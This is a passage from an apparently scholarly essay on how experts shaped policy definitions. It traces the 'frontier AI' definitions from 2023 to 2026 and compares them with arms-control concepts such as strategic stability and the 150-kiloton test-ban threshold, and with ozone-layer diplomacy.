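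People who were involved disagree about who invented the term. Several of the July paper's co-authors wrote in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that they had "introduced the term" in that paper. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who attended the summit, attributed it to OpenAI while complaining that industry had set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, asked Stilgoe for a source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, though he understood that the term was older. The record supports Ó hÉigeartaigh, since the June press release shows that the government already had the phrase before Anderljung and colleagues gave it a new and narrower meaning.

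On 10 July Anderljung and colleagues summarised the paper in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They slightly reworded the definition, changing models that "pose severe risks to" public safety to models that "severely threaten" it. The post's open questions included how the scheme would fit with the UK's £100 million taskforce, then still called the Foundation Model Taskforce.

On 7 September the government renamed that body the Frontier AI Taskforce. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quotes the definition that accompanied the new name, which matches the blog post's for 20 consecutive words, including "severely threaten". In the taskforce's progress report, the government explained the new name by citing "potentially significant frontier risks". Twelve days later a minister told Parliament that the name acknowledged the taskforce's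 role in evaluating systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security". The last five words still follow the blog post, but the weaker "significant" had replaced "severe".

### The definition at the Bletchley summit

The danger clause lasted less than two months. In October, the UK government's guide to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), redefined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could do many kinds of task and were at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day, whether or not they were dangerous.

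Officials wrote that they had built on definitions in use among "various civil society and corporate actors". The corporate definition is easy to identify as that of the industry body OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded on 26 July. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* gives this definition, which, like the government's, compares a model with the most advanced ones and includes the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The companies required a frontier model to exceed the most advanced existing models, which, read literally, no existing model can do. Officials improved on this by writing "match or exceed".

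The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses nearly the same definition but also covers some narrow AI, provided the system "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". General-purpose models do not have to meet that condition. The signatories warned elsewhere in the text of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they presented harm as a possible result of frontier models, and no longer as part of what makes a model a frontier model.

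| Date in 2023 | Source | Danger required | Capability required | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues, paper | "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" | "highly capable" | Foundation models |
| 10 July | Anderljung and colleagues, blog post | "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" | "highly capable" | Foundation models |
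| 26 July | Google, for the Frontier Model Forum | None | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Large machine-learning models that do many tasks |
| 7 September | UKTN, quoting the taskforce's definition | "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security" | "highly capable" | Foundation models |
| October | UK government, summit guide | None | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | General-purpose models |
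| 1 November | UK government, Bletchley Declaration | Only for narrow AI | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | General-purpose models and some narrow AI |

The two kinds of definition classify models differently. Suppose testers establish that the best model on the market cannot help anyone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Only the Bletchley definition would still count it as frontier AI. Now suppose an older model, which several rivals have overtaken, gives reliable instructions for making a pathogen. Only the September definition would include it, and a regulator trying to prevent catastrophes would want to know about it.

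An advantage of the Bletchley wording is that relative capability is much easier to establish than danger. Officials can compare models on public tests without working out the worst that each one could do. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves suggested looking at models that advance the state of the art, as one way of finding those that could be dangerous. Officials at Bletchley adopted this proxy but left danger out of the definition.

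The summit documents do not explain the change. One likely reason is that a definition without danger was easier to agree on, since 28 countries had to accept the declaration and the companies had products on sale. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as its examples. Under the September definition, these examples would have implied that the products might severely threaten public safety. The paper excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because AlphaFold cannot do a wide enough variety of tasks.

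The new wording was not precise either. *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), from the UK Government Office for Science, calls it "the government's chosen definition" and applies it to the large models of October 2023. The paper later says that future systems will need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". But a model that matches the most advanced models of the day already meets the definition. The paper seems to use a second idea of frontier AI, closer to a system that works independently on almost anything.

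### How the case scores on the four tests

The September definition passes the date test because the paper and the blog post came out two months earlier, but the word itself does not, because the government had already used it in June.

The match in wording between the blog post and the September definition is about as strong as such evidence gets. "Severely threaten" is an arbitrary choice of words that did not appear in the paper four days before the blog post. Officials might have copied it from a briefing or an unpublished draft rather than the post, but it would still have come from the same authors. The October definition matches the companies' wording better than the researchers'.

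The paper's definition could have reached officials by several routes, but there is no proof of which one they used. The blog post was public and mentioned the taskforce by name. Jess Whittlestone, one of the paper's lead authors, worked for a think tank that had answered the government's consultation. Another co-author, Divya Siddarth, was due to join the taskforce on secondment. She seems the most obvious link, but she may have had nothing to do with the definition. The progress report that announced her secondment also announced the taskforce's new name, and it said she "will join" to work on the social effects of models. More contact with the experts did not ensure that officials kept their wording, either. Sara Hooker, also a co-author, sat on the panel that commented on the October discussion paper, which used the definition without the danger clause.

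It remains unproved that the government would have made a different choice without the experts. In the experts' favour, ministers had chosen the name "Foundation Model Taskforce" in April and could have kept it, but something led them to change it. By the time the paper appeared, however, the government had already announced a summit on AI risk, the prime minister had met the heads of the companies, and the taskforce had a new chairman. The June press release also mentioned a public warning from a week earlier, in which dozens of experts compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. If experts did turn the government towards catastrophic risk, that warning is at least as likely a cause as the paper. Officials who had already decided to focus on risk would have found the July definition convenient. Earlier drafts of the announcement, or emails about alternative names, could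 settle the matter.

General use is the weakest of the rival explanations for the September definition, and it poorly explains even the word's use outside specialist circles. In *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, the analyst firm Futurum Group remarked in July 2023 that "frontier models" was not necessarily a widely accepted term yet. *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"* (2023), which the Center for a New American Security submitted to the White House science office that month, describes frontier systems as at the frontier of both capabilities and risks. This is probably the same group of people writing for another government rather than an independent use of the term, since Anderljung and one of his co-authors, Tim Fist, were both affiliated with the centre.

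A common source better explains the word itself. The companies, researchers and ministers were all talking to one another by the summer of 2023, and employees of some of the companies had co-written the paper. On this evidence, the researchers supplied the definition that the British government used in September 2023, but not the word, and nobody has shown that they changed the government's decisions.

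### Later laws and reports

Britain's taskforce adopted the term at the second level, and American legislators adopted it at the fourth, though they changed the definition again. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article by Michelle Lopes Maldonado for the Center for Data Innovation, compares the statutes. California, New York and Illinois all count a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, as does the draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act.

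Because this definition is based on compute, a model above the threshold remains a frontier model in law even if it proves harmless or rivals overtake it. Danger instead shapes developers' duties, since the laws are meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", which legislators defined as mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The experts' 2023 concept thus survives in two parts, with compute identifying the models and danger describing what their developers must guard against.

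The agreement between the states is weaker evidence of expert influence than it looks. In March 2026, New York's legislators dropped their training-cost test, stopped covering distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones), and adopted California's language. At least one of the matching definitions therefore came from other legislators, and researchers should not count it as a separate success for the experts.

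EU law is closer to the Bletchley definition. It defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a set amount. The developer can try to rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

Maldonado argues that the compute definitions have no strong technical basis. To support this, she links to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who had warned about the precision of their definition. She wants Congress to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, for a definition that changes over time and is based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. That would partly restore the danger clause. It would also bring back the question that Anderljung and colleagues could not resolve, of how dangerous a capability must be before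 it counts.

The most recent definition comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to lead the group behind it, and contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. The definition covers models at the frontier of capability, in general or in a specialised field, together with the agents and robots that developers build on them. It sets no fixed threshold for training compute or number of parameters. The boundary also moves with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings, so a model could enter the category when its developer gives it access to the internet. The definition brings back risk in a mild form, as a possible result of such capabilities that is hard to anticipate fully.

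The report does not represent any government's position, so its definition is expert usage and not yet adoption at any level. The definition suits a survey of how well 24 countries have prepared for the technology, but a company could not use it to tell whether a law applied to its model.

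## Arms control: strategic stability and the test-ban threshold

Governments have published few of the papers that would show why they chose their AI vocabulary, but historians have had decades to read the memoranda behind the nuclear treaties of the 1960s and 1970s. Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), published in the same journal issue as Haas's article, also gives political scientists a detailed claim to test. Adler argued that a group of American specialists had supplied the thinking behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union made the unusual promise to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's nuclear missiles.

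### How a defence can make war likelier

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling briefly set out the idea in 1960, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (reprinted 2005). He thought much of the danger lay in the weapons. If missiles can destroy other missiles on the ground, a government that expects war does better to fire first, and its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to fire earlier still. Schelling wanted both sides to have weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. He compared the result to an exchange of hostages and noted that safer forces might cost more than existing ones.

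In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) supposes that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack in order to retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire about 200 to leave it with 100. If it has 400, the enemy must destroy three-quarters of them, which takes two shots at each, or 800 missiles in all. Doubling the defender's force quadruples the number of missiles the attacker needs, so in this case the larger arsenal is safer.

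Suppose we add defences to Schelling's example, which has none. Sides A and B each have 400 single-warhead missiles, and A has interceptors that can stop 200 incoming warheads. If A strikes first and fires 300 missiles at B's silos, it destroys about 150 of B's missiles, and B has 250 left to fire at A's cities.

| Who fires first | Warheads fired at A | Arriving without a defence | Arriving with 200 interceptors |
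|---|---|---|---|
| B, with its whole force | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| A, at 300 of B's silos, after which B retaliates | 250 | 250 | 50 |

*Stability* (1958), a secret American paper on safeguards against surprise attack, estimated that fewer than 100 delivered missiles could destroy the United States beyond recovery. By that standard, A's interceptors don't help if A waits, since 200 warheads still arrive, but they may seem very useful if A attacks first. B knows this too, so in a crisis it has a reason to fire before A does. Outside a crisis, B has a reason to build 200 more missiles, one for each interceptor, which would restore the 250 arriving warheads and start an arms race.

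The example assumes that every interceptor works and that a leader might find 50 nuclear warheads on his cities bearable. No sane leader would choose that in peacetime, but one who was sure that war was coming might prefer it to 200. The conclusion also depends on what the interceptors protect. If they guard A's missile silos instead of its cities, more of A's missiles survive an attack, so B has less reason to attack.

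### The specialists and where they met

Adler's specialists came from two main backgrounds. Physicists and engineers who had worked in wartime laboratories went on advising the armed forces after 1945. Economists and mathematicians worked at RAND, a research corporation in California funded by the US Air Force. Albert Wohlstetter studied how well American bombers, and later missiles, would survive a surprise attack, and vulnerability became the main concern of RAND's analysts. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a similar view through work on civil defence. In 1957 he ran the staff of the Gaither Committee, which studied the subject for President Eisenhower, and became convinced that nothing could really protect the population in a nuclear war.

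Around 1960 many of these people met in seminars and summer studies in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Schelling's essay first appeared in a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. An enlarged version sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. A year later Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, the standard statement of what Nancy Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, calls the "Cambridge community" logic. Some members also went to the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957.

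Members disagreed on some issues. Adler describes several factions that shared common ground against rivals, much like the coalition around AI policy. The rivals included strategists who wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and campaigners who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Adler still counts the factions as one epistemic community, which suggests that such a community needs less internal agreement than Haas's four criteria imply.

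### Selection, retention and diffusion

Adler borrowed his stages from evolution, whereas Haas described uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. In Adler's account, politicians select one of several competing ideas, institutions retain it after its first supporters have left, and it then diffuses to other countries.

The 1958 paper shows that US officials were already using "stability" as a criterion for judging inspection schemes. The government adopted the concept mostly under President Kennedy. He made Wiesner his science adviser, his defence secretary Robert McNamara recruited analysts from RAND, and in 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McNamara came to believe that each side's new weapons provoked the other's, which he called an "action-reaction phenomenon". Most senior officers found the theory of stability odd. As the historian Marc Trachtenberg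 put it, it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not target Soviet missiles, or defend its own cities even if it could.

The 1958 paper listed population shelters and active defences among the things that would preserve stability as missiles improved. Officials therefore had the word "stability" before they had the argument against defences, and could have used it to support a different policy.

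Keeping strategic stability in US policy was a struggle. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a light missile defence with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. In 1969 President Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same equipment mainly to protect missile silos. At least on paper, that change followed stability reasoning. Scientists testified against the programme in the Senate, and Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported it, complained that about ninety per cent of those who normally spoke in public on defence were on the other side. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main criterion for choosing weapons and designing an agreement with Moscow. As a founder of the theory he was hardly a neutral witness, but its vocabulary had outlasted two administrations.

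The idea reached the Soviet Union by several routes. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on how missile defence would affect the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American study group under the Harvard chemist Paul Doty met from 1965 until 1975. At first the argument had little effect. Moscow paraded what looked like an anti-missile system in November 1964, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected McNamara's case against missile defences. Formal talks began in 1969. By November 1971 a Soviet military writer, V. V. Larionov, was arguing in a Moscow journal for a changed concept of "strategic sufficiency". Adler treats Larionov's position, which the foreign minister Andrei Gromyko later repeated, as almost official.

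The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty followed in May 1972. It limited each side to two defensive sites and had no expiry date, while the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed with it, froze the number of launchers for only five years. The treaty's preamble summarises the specialists' reasoning that limits on missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war.

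### Cost, politics, parity and protest

The case passes three of the four tests of expert influence. The idea preceded the treaty, the treaty's preamble repeats the argument, and people carried it to both governments through known channels. The fourth, that the two governments would have acted differently without the idea, is hard to show.

James Cameron, a historian at King's College London, argues in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their own dominance, and that the search for stability cannot by itself explain the negotiations. Nixon wanted a missile defence as a bargaining chip, but senators attacked it as expensive and technically hopeless, and its funding passed by one vote in August 1969. The Soviet Union was catching up quickly in missiles, yet Nixon could expect little money for new weapons because the backlash against the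 Vietnam War was turning into a revolt against military spending in general. By late 1970 he had nothing to show on Vietnam or China and needed a success, so the White House hurried the arms talks along. The outline agreement of May 1971 addressed Moscow's main worry, American defensive technology.

Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the deal, but he told Congress that it reduced fear by reducing the causes of fear. Cameron describes this as Schelling's argument adapted for a wider audience. It looks very much as if Nixon found an expert justification for a decision he had made on other grounds.

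Adler concedes that Soviet leaders had other motives too. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, and they wanted recognised equality, better relations with the West and money for the civilian economy. Some scholars date the change in Soviet military doctrine to 1964 or 1965, soon after the Udaipur meeting and before most of the Doty group's work.

These explanations account well for why the two governments wanted some agreement in 1972. They account less well for why the permanent part of it restricted *defences*, though Soviet fear of American technology explains much of this. They are also not fully independent of the experts. Senators who voted against the system had heard from scientists both that it would not work and that it might provoke a larger Soviet arsenal. Public anger about Vietnam would have produced opposition to military spending anyway, but probably not the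 objection about the Soviet arsenal.

American behaviour outside the treaty is the best evidence that the theory of strategic stability did not determine policy. The United States was fitting its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that could hit separate targets. The administration expected to have about 3,200 of these when the Interim Agreement expired in 1977. Anyone applying the theory consistently would have tried to limit them before almost anything else.

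Suppose again that each warhead has Schelling's even odds of destroying a missile, and that each side has 400 missiles. An attacker with single-warhead missiles cannot cut the other side to 100, because that takes 800 warheads. With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 267 missiles and keeps 133 in reserve. The number of launchers has not changed, so this would not violate a treaty that limits only launchers.

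The specialists seem to have shaped the form of the 1972 treaty and given both governments a respectable way to explain it, but the evidence does not show that they caused the decision to sign.

### Schelling's complaint

Schelling thought that negotiators had lost sight of the purpose of arms control. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, summarised Schelling's 1985 article in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Schelling called the ABM Treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". After 1972, he wrote, interest shifted "from the character of weapons to their numbers". Negotiators haggled over totals and tried to match whatever the other side had, but neglected accuracy, speed of delivery and the number of warheads per target, which determine whether a first strike could work.

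The number of missiles had become a poor proxy for stability, but it survived because everyone could count missiles and understand the result. Schelling had partly foreseen the problem in his 1960 essay. He warned that judging a single weapon would take a good deal of strategic analysis, that experts would disagree, and that a new discovery might make the answer obsolete within a year. He also doubted that governments could ever negotiate a detailed definition of a stable force, and hoped that each side would instead build safer forces on its own and let the other side see this.

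Krepon agreed with Schelling about weapons designed to destroy other weapons, but argued that total numbers of weapons still show whether countries are moving in a safer direction, and that falling totals help sustain the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cameron defends the technological race itself. America's allies doubted that it would risk its own cities for theirs, and visible improvements to its arsenal reassured them. Without that reassurance, some might have built their own bombs. On this view, American governments ignored part of Schelling's advice because they were pursuing a wider kind of safety than he had in mind.

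### What the concept left out

Gallagher goes further and blames the concept. In her account, stability analysis treats arms control as a technical adjustment of forces, with politics as an outside disturbance. Yet every calculation begins with political assumptions, such as what the other side's leaders want or what would deter them. Officials in the Reagan administration assumed that Soviet leaders planned to fight and win a nuclear war, so they concluded that American superiority and a large missile defence would be *stabilising*. The Cambridge community had used the same word to support the opposite policy. Gallagher quotes the analyst Pavel Podvig, who observed that almost any arrangement of forces could be called stable or unstable "depending on the politics of the moment". In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty.

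Gallagher draws part of her evidence that the concept restricted people's thinking from Carol Cohn, who spent a year in the mid-1980s among defence analysts at MIT. Cohn had to learn their language before anyone would take her seriously. Once she was fluent, she had trouble asking what political purpose a nuclear exchange could serve, because the vocabulary dealt only with which side had more weapons left. This is one person's experience, though she observed the analysts closely. Gallagher also points to Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who shared some of the Cambridge community's views but raised awkward political questions, and whom few American specialists now read.

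Arms control displaced disarmament more than any other idea. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that arms-control specialists worked hard to dismiss disarmament as utopian and destabilising. Schelling held that in a nearly disarmed world a small act of cheating would bring a large advantage, so a new arms race might be more violent. Wilson replies that this conclusion also suited the weapons laboratories and contractors that many of the specialists advised. He adds that strategists were calling for protected missiles before they had a theory of stability, and often used the theory afterwards to defend policies they preferred for other reasons.

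Gallagher accepts that the narrow framing was useful in the 1960s, when a technical case for modest limits attracted people who supported neither an unrestricted arms race nor complete disarmament. She thinks it stopped being useful when treaty opponents learned to make their objections in the same technical terms.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The fiercest arguments over technical evidence concerned the 150-kiloton limit on the yield of underground nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, prohibits tests above that limit. A kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

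Schelling would not have expected a 150-kiloton limit to hold easily. In the 1960 essay he argued that a complete halt to testing would be more durable than a selective one, because both sides would recognise a breach at once. A breach of the 150-kiloton limit would be harder to recognise, because explosions of 140 and 160 kilotons look almost the same to outside observers.

Outsiders did not even measure kilotons. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, and distant seismometers record the ground motion. From the first waves to arrive, seismologists calculate a body-wave magnitude, written *m*. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra unit means ten times the motion. They then convert magnitude into yield, *Y*, in kilotons:

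*m* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the test site. Seismic waves lose more energy in the hot upper mantle beneath Nevada, where the Americans tested, than in the colder, older rock beneath Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, the main Soviet site. An explosion of the same size therefore produces a stronger distant signal from Semipalatinsk. The seismologist John Murphy published a formula for Nevada with *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81. For Semipalatinsk, Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine (1992) used *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75.

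The estimated yield in kilotons is ten raised to the power of (magnitude − *a*) ÷ *b*. For a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives an exponent of (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, or a yield of about 490 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives an exponent of (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons.

| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
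| 5.7 | about 160 kilotons | about 45 kilotons |
| 5.9 | about 280 kilotons | about 85 kilotons |
| 6.1 | about 490 kilotons | about 160 kilotons |

A Soviet test exactly at the limit would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.08. Applying the Nevada formula to it would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. Even with the right formula, a magnitude reading that is 0.1 too high raises the yield estimate by about 36 per cent.

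The negotiators knew about the problem, so they included a protocol under which the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of past explosions, allowing each to calibrate its instruments. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime, but American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields without the data they needed to do so accurately.

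### Accusations of cheating and the 1988 measurements

By the early 1980s the US government was correcting for the difference between the US and Soviet test sites, but the size of the correction was in dispute. With a small correction, several Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of them were a "likely violation", while admitting that the evidence was ambiguous. Some academic seismologists disagreed. Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes of Columbia University published estimates that year based on surface waves, which travel through the upper layers of the earth and lose less energy in the mantle, and concluded that the Soviet Union was complying. In 1986, according to press reports, the CIA changed its own method and lowered its estimates by about a fifth, but the administration kept making the accusation.

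The two sides also disagreed about how strict verification had to be. Gallagher explains that the Cambridge community would accept "adequate" verification, which could detect a militarily significant violation before it did harm. Reagan's officials demanded "effective" verification because they believed even minor cheating could bring an advantage. Some of them asked for on-site inspection because they were sure that Moscow would refuse it. Uncertainty about whether a test was 140 or 180 kilotons mattered little under the "adequate" standard, but under the "effective" standard it was a reason not to ratify the treaty, even though ratification would have provided the calibration data.

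In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions at close range, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In the American method, technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and scientists could calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing, without assuming anything about the mantle. The governments had agreed on yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Soviet explosion registered a magnitude of about 6.0 on distant instruments. The Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 370 kilotons, and the Semipalatinsk formula converts it to about 117.

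The experiment provided much stronger evidence about the size of the correction than about whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit. It was one explosion in one part of the Soviet test site, and it could not reveal the yield of a test carried out in 1980. But analysts could now convert the recorded magnitudes of older tests into yields with more confidence. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had concluded in its 1988 report *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. It relied on the whole distribution of estimates because each could be wrong by a factor of up to two, so some legal tests would appear to exceed the limit.

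The dispute was over a conversion formula that is not in the treaty's main text. In June 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty finally came into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October. Legislators who now use training compute as a proxy for dangerous capability rely on a conversion much less certain than the treaty's formula.

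## Environmental treaties: ozone, critical loads, fish catches and two degrees

The seismologists who argued over the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests were helping to enforce a number that diplomats had already chosen. Experts have usually been involved earlier in environmental treaties, because without their instruments nobody would know that the ozone layer was thinning or that rain was making a lake acidic. This gave them the chance to supply the concept, the way to measure it and the numerical limit. Governments have mostly set the limit themselves, and in ocean fishing the US government may have supplied the concept as well.

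### Haas on the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are nonflammable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers used for decades in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Ozone there absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

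In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gave much of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared their concern. He drew on more than 35 interviews and on files from the US State Department and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In his account, the community's members collected findings, passed them to governments and manufacturers, and helped both to write policies, which affected when the controls came and how strict they were. Their most important success was with the US government and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, whose decisions changed the situation for other governments and firms.

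Haas's list of members makes this claim hard to test. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* sets out the list by institution. It includes Rowland, Molina and NASA's Robert Watson, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so if he belonged to the community, its influence on the American position is partly true by definition. Testing the claim then requires evidence that the scientists changed the officials' minds, or that these officials acted differently from others in the same posts. Benedick (2005) later told a Senate committee that the ozone history illustrates the "critical role" of science and scientists in public policy. He knew the talks first-hand, but on Haas's reading he also belonged to the group he was praising.

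### Ecologists in Mediterranean ministries

Haas had used a better design for this question in an earlier study. In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean agreed on a joint plan against pollution, and by 1980 they had signed treaties on dumping, oil spills and pollution from land. In a 1989 article and a book, *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), Haas compared what their governments did next. Controls were generally stronger where ecologists and marine scientists held posts in the responsible ministries. Algeria's government had dismissed pollution control in the early 1970s as a luxury that would slow industrial growth, but it came to support controls after environmental specialists gained positions in the administration.

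Haas and his colleagues recommended this kind of comparison in 1992, between countries with and without active experts and within one country over time. It comes closer than the ozone study to showing what governments would have done without the experts. But a government that already worries about dirty beaches has more reason to set up an environment ministry and hire ecologists, so its concern may have led to the appointments rather than resulted from them. The Algerian case somewhat weakens this objection because the government's view changed, but it is only one country. UNEP also gave equipment and training to laboratories in poorer countries, so those governments had a reason to take part whether or not the ecologists had persuaded them.

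In another account, which Parson reviews in *International Environmental Negotiations* (1997), UNEP itself did much of the early work of assembling the network of experts that later influenced its member states. It found people with common interests, sometimes in different parts of the same government, and brought them together.

### Litfin's knowledge brokers

In *Ozone discourses* (1994), Litfin studied the same negotiations as Haas but reached a different conclusion. According to Parson, she set out to apply Haas's theory and found that her evidence did not support its simplest version, in which scientists first agree and then persuade governments to cooperate. The scientists had not fully agreed, and their findings were consistent with several policies.

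Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer in the long run, but by 1983 it had lowered its estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent. In May 1985 a British team reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted this, as Grundmann points out in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, and scientists needed more than two years to explain it. They did not establish that ozone was declining worldwide until 1988, the year after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

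The forecasts also depended on guesses about the economy, such as how many refrigerators people would buy. Haas cites a calculation in which the expected damage to health was 90 per cent greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year than if they grew by 1.2 per cent. The atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone told Congress that if the models were wrong by a factor of two, the problem could be half as big or twice as big. Industry concluded from this uncertainty that governments should wait for proof, while supporters of controls concluded that governments should adopt them as insurance.

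Litfin therefore attributed the most influence to "knowledge brokers", who select research findings and restate them in a form that officials can use. Some of them worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1986, for example, EPA officials were saying that chlorine would stop accumulating in the atmosphere only if CFC production fell by 85 per cent at once, because CFCs last for decades or longer in the air. This claim did not depend on how much ozone would disappear by 2085, on which the models disagreed. Two officials who accept the same chemistry can therefore reach different conclusions. One who starts from a 2 per cent loss of ozone sees little reason to hurry, while one who starts from the rising chlorine will think a 50 per cent cut too small.

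The phrase "ozone hole" had a similar effect. Grundmann notes that people had previously talked about a gradual "thinning" of the ozone layer. The hole was officially not a topic at the Montreal talks because nobody had yet explained it, but coloured satellite pictures of it appeared widely in newspapers, and he thinks they influenced the result.

Haas and Litfin disagree mainly about where the experts' power came from, since members of Haas's community did agree that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and his theory already includes a stage of interpretation. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), a review of Litfin's book, reports her view that scientists influenced policy through their skill at persuasion and their standing as experts, and that their institutional position was not decisive. If so, groups without official posts should sometimes have succeeded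 too. Environmental organisations did gain influence after Montreal, once they had learned to argue from scientific assessments. The EPA's case cannot settle the question because the agency had both an official position and a persuasive way of describing the problem.

### DuPont and American pressure

DuPont opposed controls for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, and then argued that no such evidence existed. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why the company changed its mind in 1986. In June of that year, two of its scientists ran atmospheric models with up-to-date growth figures, and nearly every scenario led to significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not rise further, and senior managers accepted this. In September the company announced its support for international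 limits, which Maxwell and Briscoe call the critical moment of the controversy.

The limits were also good for business. American consumers and regulators had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, and the remaining CFC trade was barely profitable. DuPont knew of substitutes but expected them to cost five to ten times as much, so nobody would buy them while CFCs were on sale. A treaty would remove CFCs from sale everywhere and prevent a repeat of the 1970s, when American producers lost sales at home while their European rivals carried on. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division said there was "an opportunity for a billion-pound market out there", according to Dialogue Earth.

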